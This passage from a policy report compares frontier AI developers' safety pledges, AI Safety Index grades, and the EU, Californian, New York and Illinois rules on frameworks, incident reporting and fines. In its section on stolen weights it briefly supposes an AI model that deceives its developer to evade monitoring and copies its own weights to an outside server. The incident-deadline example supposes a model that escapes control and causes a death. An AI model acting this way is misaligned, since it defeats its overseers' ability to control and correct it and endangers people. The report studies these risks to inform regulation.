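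The table sorts all 20 signatories by home country. The published frameworks are those named in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Home country | Framework published by December 2025 | Partial document | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | None | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
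| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | None | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None | None |
| France | None | None | Mistral AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that failed to publish a framework, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

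Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were among the original signatories and had almost nine months before the summit to keep their pledges. Some other companies may have had little time, because the UK government added signatories to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the 16 original signatories against each part of the pledge and found that most fell short, including Meta and xAI, even though both had published documents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the group's finding that six companies met the commitments in full, four met them partly and six did not meet them.

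xAI had published only a draft in February. As Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported, it then missed the deadline it had set itself for a final version. That version appeared in August, six months after the summit.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a safety report, often called a model card, at the same time. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this broke Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than existing ones. The promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google had advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

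Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. TIME reported in August 2025 that on 28 April Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. In it, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Google also mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the activist group PauseAI had published the letter. The lawmakers objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research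 and Dreadnode. Google had earlier called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

Google can reasonably argue that it kept the pledge, because the promise to report on a model's capabilities and limitations does not say that the report must appear on the day of release, and Google had labelled the March version a preview. But on that reading, a company could leave a model in public use for months before reporting on it, as long as it kept calling the model a preview. Nobody disputes that people used Gemini 2.5 Pro for over a month before they could read the detailed test results, but without an agreed deadline, the two sides can keep disagreeing about whether the delay broke the pledge.

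Google's 77% from Wang and colleagues does not reflect any of this, because their evidence ended three months before the release.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

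| Company | Home country | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | C | 2.01 | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu (listed as Z.ai) | China | D− | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
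| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | D− | D | No |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral AI | France | F | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

One sentence in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it keeps its pledges. DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F for safety frameworks, but only Mistral had broken a promise to publish one, since DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. The index also covers matters that few pledges mention, such as military work. Companies without a framework got some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

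The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. A company that rewrites a promise before having to act on it hasn't strictly broken it, so a count of broken promises would miss these changes. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, which the reviewers considered the most detailed.

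Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported Mistral's objection to the index. Mistral says the institute's approach penalises companies that release their model weights, and that its own customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argues that open models allow independent scrutiny, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

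Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, and it is very hard to stop them once they have the weights. But Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release weights, and all three scored higher. Mistral could publish a safety framework without changing how it releases models, as Meta did in 2025 while still offering its Llama models for download. A company that cannot recall a model after release arguably has more need for a policy for deciding whether to release it.

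The reviewers' opinions also affect the grades, because each reviewer could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. Axios noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. The reviewers' opinions probably matter most for existential safety, where they had to judge plans for controlling future systems and no company got above a D+. A less worried panel might have given higher grades there but would still have found that Mistral had no framework.

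### Whether home country explains the scores

The three failing companies come from three continents, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". That conclusion fits the bottom of the ranking better than the top, where all four leading companies are American or American-owned. The five American or American-owned companies in the ranking average 1.78, against 0.74 for the three Chinese companies. But scores within the American group range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice the gap between the two averages, and xAI scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba.

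Other evidence also shows wide differences between companies in the same country. OpenAI scored highest and Apple lowest in the White House study, and both are American. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had two Seoul signatories, and only one in each country published a full framework.

China shows the clearest national pattern, since none of its three Seoul signatories published a framework. This may be partly because Chinese companies already answer to detailed national rules. The rules require them, for example, to report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse to the authorities, but do not specifically address catastrophic risks. OpenAI, by contrast, said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A company that deals mainly with a regulator has less reason to write a public policy, and it will score lower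 in an index based largely on public documents. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each area. It attributed the ratings of Zhipu and Alibaba largely to those rules rather than to the companies' own leadership.

Mistral's last place is only weak evidence that EU regulation makes no difference. The EU's rules cover models sold there wherever the developer is based, so they should affect Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Mistral. The institute noted that five companies, all American or American-owned, had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and it may tell regulators things it does not publish.

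Companies' rankings track whether they answered the survey more closely than they track nationality. The five companies that answered took the top five places, though Zhipu, in fifth, beat Alibaba by only 0.01. Answering gives reviewers more evidence and is itself one of the indicators. But companies that take safety more seriously may also be more willing to answer, so the pattern does not show how much answering helped. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not respond. One reviewer also found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, so the missing response is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

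### What the scores show about conduct

OpenAI scored 83% in the White House study, a C in the index and 33% in SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks. These results are compatible because the studies used different standards. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard of public evidence, a much lower bar than SaferAI's. Comparing companies within one study is therefore safer than comparing scores across studies, and all three studies placed Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of Meta.

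A company can also keep a promise without leaving evidence that outsiders can judge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, but the Future of Life Institute noted that the forum did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident the information covered. The announcement would be accurate whether the companies had exchanged urgent warnings every week or a few trivial notes in a year.

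Even when a company provides details, graders usually have to trust the company. The index records that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into practice, but the source is Anthropic's own survey response. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

A company that discloses more can draw criticism that its competitors avoid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing of its models related to its own internal use. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers criticised it for leaving that period largely unassessed. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they have not disclosed enough for anyone to tell.

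It is even harder to know whether a pledge changed what a company did. All 16 companies in the White House study had reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it without the pledge. To check the company's account, an independent auditor would need access to internal records, security systems and unpublished test results.

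## How different laws change what a pledge requires

The Seoul commitments leave each company to decide which dangers its safety framework covers, how much of the framework to publish and when to tell a government that something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 now remove some of that discretion. These laws differ enough that a developer selling one model in all four places has to meet several sets of requirements for the same pledge.

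The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it gives little detail on how to comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail, expanding those duties into ten commitments on safety and security. Developers may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

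Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the three American laws use the same "core regulatory template", and many of their definitions match word for word. Like the EU, the states decide which models to cover mainly by the computing used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The table draws on a comparison that METR updated in July 2026 and on the texts of the state laws.

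| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and of smaller ones the AI Office designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
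| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; loss of control | As in California | As in California |
| What the public gets | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework; a report on each new model | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit |
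| What only the authority gets | Full framework, full model report, incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |

In early December 2026, then, only the EU's and California's rules are in force.

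### Agreement on procedure

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six are state bills, including the three that became law. The others are the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also cover the security of models and their weights.

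CSIS found that the texts differ widely in which models and risks these procedures cover, how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and whether anyone besides the developer has duties. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have regulated the operators of large computing clusters. The EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any of the states.

The agreement among the nine texts on procedure is weaker evidence of a consensus than it might seem. CSIS points out that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped shape the texts, and that the state bills grew more alike as they lost their most controversial provisions. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and an early version of the RAISE Act would have stopped them from deploying high-risk models. Neither provision became law.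 The requirements that the texts share are partly those that remained after industry objected to the others.

The Seoul commitments include a promise to halt, but none of the three state laws orders a company to hold back a dangerous model. The laws do require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so a promise to halt becomes binding if a company has written it into its framework. Meta's 2025 framework contains such a promise, while Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay only under certain conditions. The same law can therefore make halting compulsory for one company and optional for the other, even if their models are equally dangerous.

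The Code comes closer to the Seoul promise. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. But the signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office can question those criteria, which no one could do under the Seoul text, but the Code sets no common limit.

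A pledge of outside testing also requires different things in different places. Under the Code, signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators. California and New York only require large developers to disclose the extent of outside involvement, so a company could comply by reporting that there was none. Illinois will add a yearly audit of whether a developer followed the required procedures.

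### Which developers the laws reach

If a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offers it in both Europe and California, the model's training compute is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of California's.

In the EU, the company must assess and reduce the model's risks, secure it and report serious incidents. If it has signed the Code, it must also give the AI Office its framework and, before release, a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. In California, it has none of these duties for this model. SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

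The company's obligations could change in either place. The AI Office may exempt a model above 10²⁵ FLOP or designate one below it. California counts fine-tuning and other later training along with the original run, so if the company used more than 7 × 10²⁵ additional FLOP to improve the model, the total would pass 10²⁶ and SB 53 would apply.

Many models may fall between the EU's threshold and the states' threshold. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By those figures, the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models as the states'. The real number above 10²⁶ is probably higher, because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used. CSIS concluded that California's law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI, while METR also names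 Google and Anthropic among the companies that the state laws govern. Outsiders cannot easily settle which companies are covered, because that depends on the undisclosed computing figures.

A company with yearly revenue of $200 million might train a larger model, using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU has no revenue minimum, although the Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. In California the company is a "frontier developer" but not a "large" one, so most of the law does not apply to it. It does not have to write a framework, publish a risk assessment or send the state summaries of the risks from using its model internally.

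The company must still publish basic facts when it releases the model, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees for raising concerns. New York and Illinois set the same revenue threshold, and both fine only large developers for failing to publish or report.

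California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is reasonable for a company whose models trail far behind the leaders, but the company in this example has a frontier model, and its low revenue doesn't make the model safer. The legislators conceded that smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The law he signed a year later still has a computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold.

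The revenue test also lags, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If the company's revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not count as large until January 2028. The company cannot avoid the test by splitting itself up, because the law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

State laws may apply to developers based in other states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's comparison, notes that SB 53 does not expressly limit itself to developers based in California and may apply to companies elsewhere. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but a popular online model would almost certainly meet that test. Unlike California, New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

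### Which harms count

The three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

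A criminal gang might use a model to help it attack a regional power grid, causing $300 million of permanent damage but no injuries. If the model's developer had signed the Code, it would have to tell the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved. The attack would not meet the states' definition of a catastrophe, because the damage is too small. Even $2 billion of damage would not meet it, because people directed the attack. The state definitions concentrate on models that act alone, whereas the Code also covers people who use models to attack others.

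The Code also includes harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out. Signatories must assess every risk that the Code names, even those missing from their own frameworks, so they have less freedom than they had under the Seoul commitments. Cohere excluded radiological and nuclear risks from its framework, but it has signed the Code and would have to assess both for any model that the EU's safety rules cover. Cyberattacks are not among the four dangers in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the Code and the state laws all include them in some form, so Anthropic has to address them somewhere in its compliance documents.

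State laws, however, cover risks from companies' internal use of their models, which EU rules may miss. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks during development, but only for models they intend to offer in the EU. Developers often use their newest models internally for months, and may never release some of them. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois will require the same.

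### What the public can read

The state laws rely on publication, while the EU relies more on its regulator. A large developer in California must publish its framework on its website and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

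A signatory of the Code gives the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it. Before releasing each model, the signatory also sends the office a report on the model's design and abilities, the company's tests and safeguards, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It publishes only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, an existing one.

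The European regulator therefore learns more than its Californian counterpart, although European citizens are entitled to read less than Californians are. The difference in public access matters less in practice because anyone can read a framework that a company puts online for California. Californians cannot read the reports held in Brussels, which are confidential.

Both systems address the complaint from SaferAI's researchers that companies change their frameworks without a clear record. State law gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. The Code requires a company to send the AI Office its framework with a dated log of how and why each version changed. Neither system stops a company from weakening its framework. A company that drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, can comply by publishing the new text and its reasons for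 the change.

Incident reports stay out of public view almost everywhere. In California they are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets. Members of the public can also submit reports through the same state portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page from Cal OES, the emergency agency that runs the portal. Readers will have to rely on yearly official summaries, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and in 2029 in Illinois.

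### Stolen weights and no injuries

If hackers copy a frontier model's weights from a company's servers, they can run the model without the company's safeguards, so a government would probably want to know quickly, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

Under the Code, the theft of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, and a signatory must report it to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. In California, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the company would probably not have to report it.

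New York and Illinois use the same words. The RAISE Act as the New York State Senate (2026) rewrote it and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both count the theft or escape of weights as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An earlier version from the New York State Senate was stricter, counting it as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. New York dropped that provision when it aligned its law with California's.

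The states' emergency rule doesn't clearly close this gap. Developers must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a literal reading, a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not such an incident, even if the thieves are known terrorists. A court might read the law more broadly, and a sensible company would call the police even if the law didn't require it.

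The answer can change if the model copies its own weights. All three state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer could therefore have to report a model that deceived it to evade monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server, even if there was no injury. The distinction between a human thief and a deceptive model makes little sense for a government worried about who holds the weights.

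### When each clock starts

The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but they start from different events.

| Deadline | Where | What the developer must report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, New York, Illinois | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |
| 2 days | EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
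| 72 hours | New York | Any critical safety incident | Determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| 72 hours | Illinois | Any critical safety incident | Learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
| 5 days | EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| 10 days | EU Code | A person's death | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
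| 15 days | EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| 15 days | California | Any critical safety incident | Discovering the incident |

CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day limit, but the bill text and METR's comparison both say 72 hours.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends partly on when the reporting period starts. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and causes a fatal accident at a factory on 1 March. The developer hears about the death that day, finds records on 5 March that make the model's involvement likely, and confirms the cause on 12 March. In New York and Illinois, a report would be due by 8 March, three days after the developer had good reason to believe the model was involved. The Code covers reasonable suspicion as well as proof, so its ten days probably also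 run from 5 March and end on 15 March. California's 15 days end on 20 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it found the records. If it did so only when it confirmed the cause, they end on 27 March, 19 days after the New York and Illinois deadline.

California's vaguer trigger for the reporting deadline gives companies a reason to investigate slowly. New York and Illinois partly avoid this by starting the deadline when a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if it hasn't formally reached a conclusion. But the deadline still won't start if the company doesn't look for those facts. The Code is the strictest on this point because signatories must also search for evidence of incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media.

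Officials in New York might hear about an incident before officials in Brussels, who would eventually know much more about it. The three states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend their reports later but do not have to. Under the Code, the first report must also describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. Signatories must then update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

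The shorter American deadlines also apply to far fewer events. If someone used a model's advice to poison one person, a signatory of the Code would have ten days to report the death. In the three states, the company normally wouldn't have to report it, because one death from misuse is well short of a catastrophe and no one lost control of the model.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both everyday and frontier AI. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and they have further duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. A separate article covers the largest systems, and the government's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as California's.

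Companies above the Korean threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Unlike SB 53, the Korean Act has no revenue minimum for this duty and does not require the company to publish a framework. The $200 million company with the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would therefore have more obligations under the Korean Act than under SB 53, although Korean citizens would not necessarily see the results. Neither the Act's article on large systems nor SB 53 would cover the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

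China has no single AI law, and its rules depend on the kind of service rather than the size of the model. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services companies offer to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Providers must keep out content the state prohibits. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

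Both example companies would have to comply with China's rules if they offered a chatbot to the Chinese public. These rules apply more broadly than the American ones in that they cover companies regardless of computing power or revenue, and they apply before a service launches. But they mainly govern the content a model produces for the public. They exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, and they do not require companies to set a threshold for severe risks. Zhipu could follow the Interim Measures in full without writing the framework it promised in Seoul.

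### Companies outside the Code, or partly inside it

The European differences would be smaller if every developer had signed the Code. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories when the European Commission first announced them. In September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers only the most advanced models, so it may never apply to many of the signatories, which are small firms.

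Of the thirteen large developers compared in the first section, seven have signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, Nvidia, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. Meta openly declined, but the absence of the other four does not show that they refused. Some may not offer a model in the EU that the safety chapter applies to.

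A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta must show that it meets the same legal duties through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, but on safety it has made the same commitments as Anthropic, despite its much lower grade in the AI Safety Index. A signature shows which method of compliance a company has chosen, but is little indication of how well it will comply.

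There are reasonable arguments for allowing another route. A company may have a different safeguard that works as well as the one in the Code, and the Code's drafters want regulators to recognise new methods that achieve equal or better results at lower cost. The Code also says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Non-signatories may face closer attention. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

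The drawback of the alternative is that outsiders do not know what it contains. A signatory's minimum duties are public, including the number of days it has to report a stolen model. For a non-signatory, the Commission has to judge a different set of measures, and people who use the model may never learn which ones the Commission accepted.

A lot could depend on that judgement when companies report incidents. The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not set the Code's deadlines of two, five, ten and 15 days. Its definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but does not separately name cybersecurity breaches. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, noted that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents did not address general-purpose models, and pointed companies to the Code instead.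 If hackers stole weights from Anthropic and Meta on the same day, Anthropic would have five days to tell the AI Office. Meta could argue that it had longer, or that a theft that had caused no harm was not yet a serious incident.

The Commission could reject that argument and insist that Meta's alternative match the Code's deadlines. The law gives it the means to do so, and if it uses them consistently, Europeans will have roughly the same protection whether or not a developer signs. Signatories may also differ from one another at first, because the Commission accepted that some would need time to put every measure in place, including those on cybersecurity.

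Protection is less equal across borders. A company that strengthens its model's safeguards to satisfy the AI Office will often release the same version in California, where users benefit without a legal right to those safeguards. Tighter security around weights helps people everywhere, because a stolen model can do harm in any country. But while California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, SB 53 makes no provision for sending them to the AI Office or any other foreign regulator.

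## Who can enforce a pledge, and with what penalties

If OpenAI breaks a promise it made in Seoul, the governments that collected the promise cannot fine it. California might be able to fine it if the same promise appears in the safety framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53. The European Commission could act if the conduct also breaks the AI Act, and a customer could sue if the promise was in its contract with OpenAI.

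| Route | Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law that binds a company to its own framework | State attorney general | Seek fines | The company writes the framework |
| EU regulation | European Commission, through the AI Office | Demand information and access, fine the company, keep a model off the market | May not cover research and testing |
| Consumer, nuisance and liability law | State attorneys general; people and companies that suffered harm | Seek court orders, penalties or damages | They must prove deception or harm |
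| Contract | The other party | Claim damages or end the contract | Outsiders usually cannot use it |
| Reputation | Customers, investors, staff, journalists | Leave, sell shares, resign, criticise | Nobody has to act |

### How large the fines can be

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. As METR explains, violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement and failing to follow the company's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. New York and Illinois set similar penalties. Illinois can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file.

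The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €100 million it amounts to 15% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

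California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation does not increase with a company's revenue. It is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", and 0.01% of revenue for a company that makes $10 billion. Ignoring exchange rates, California would have to prove about 300 violations by the $10 billion company to match the EU's maximum fine. One episode could include several violations, such as skipping a test that the company's framework requires and then publishing a report that claims the test was run. But SB 53 does not specify how to count a failure that lasts for months.

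The EU can also keep a model off its market. If the €10 billion company earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, that is about €208 million a month, so six weeks without EU sales would cost it roughly as much revenue as the maximum fine. The Commission's draft procedural rules of March 2026 would let it block a model in this way as an interim measure. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, supported the power but wanted the draft changed because it seemed to allow interim measures only before formal proceedings opened and did not say clearly whether they applied to models already on sale. Uuk also pointed out that the Act and the draft both mention periodic penalties, which build up until a company complies, without setting their size or the grounds for imposing them.

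### Why the chance of enforcement matters

The effect of a fine depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be fined. If the €10 billion company sees a 1% chance of the maximum fine, its expected cost is €3 million. If it sees a 50% chance of a fine one-tenth as large, its expected cost is €15 million.

Suppose skipping a required safeguard lets a company release a model early and earn €20 million extra. For the larger company, the €300 million maximum fine outweighs this gain only if the chance of paying it is above 20/300, or about 7%. The company with a turnover of €100 million would be €5 million better off even if it were certain to pay its €15 million maximum. A single $1 million fine in California would also be too small to outweigh the gain. These calculations leave out bad publicity, court orders and lost market access, which could easily matter more than the fine.

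Regulators first have to find out that something went wrong. The Next Web reported in July that the EU unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. These staff may have to read a long report, check outside evaluations and follow up on incidents for each model that the EU's safety rules cover.

The Commission's draft rules would make that small staff more effective by giving evaluators access to model weights, the computers that host the model and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission could also make a company turn off logging that tracks the evaluation, so that the company couldn't see what was being tested and adapt the model's behaviour to pass.

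Employees are another source of information. California protects workers based there who report to the government what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of SB 53, including a company's failure to follow its published framework. METR notes that Illinois' protection for good-faith disclosures does not specify who must receive them, so it may also cover an employee who goes to the press. The AI Office runs an online tool for whistleblowers.

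Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission about its developer. Uuk worries that few will complain, because the developer could retaliate by charging them more or cutting off their access. He recommends keeping complainants' identities confidential by default. The draft also doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluation results. If it keeps them private, a fine will do less to warn other developers, and a company deciding whether to pause will learn little about its competitors.

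### Fining companies for breaking their own rules

A law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break. For example, Company A might promise to stop training any model that scores above 50% on a named bioweapons test until an outside laboratory has reviewed it, while Company B promises only that it "may consider further safeguards where appropriate". If each then trained a model that scored 60% and carried on without a review, California could fine Company A but would have little case against Company B, even though Company A made the better promise. Company A's lawyers might well advise it to copy Company B's wording, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the change and its reasons.

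A higher fine would encourage companies to keep their promises but also to promise less, so it would not solve this by itself.

It is hard to tell how much this incentive has affected frameworks. SaferAI's researchers found phrases like "may consider" in most of the frameworks they read in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so its fines are unlikely to be the main cause of this wording. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and a $1 million fine is small for a company of its size.

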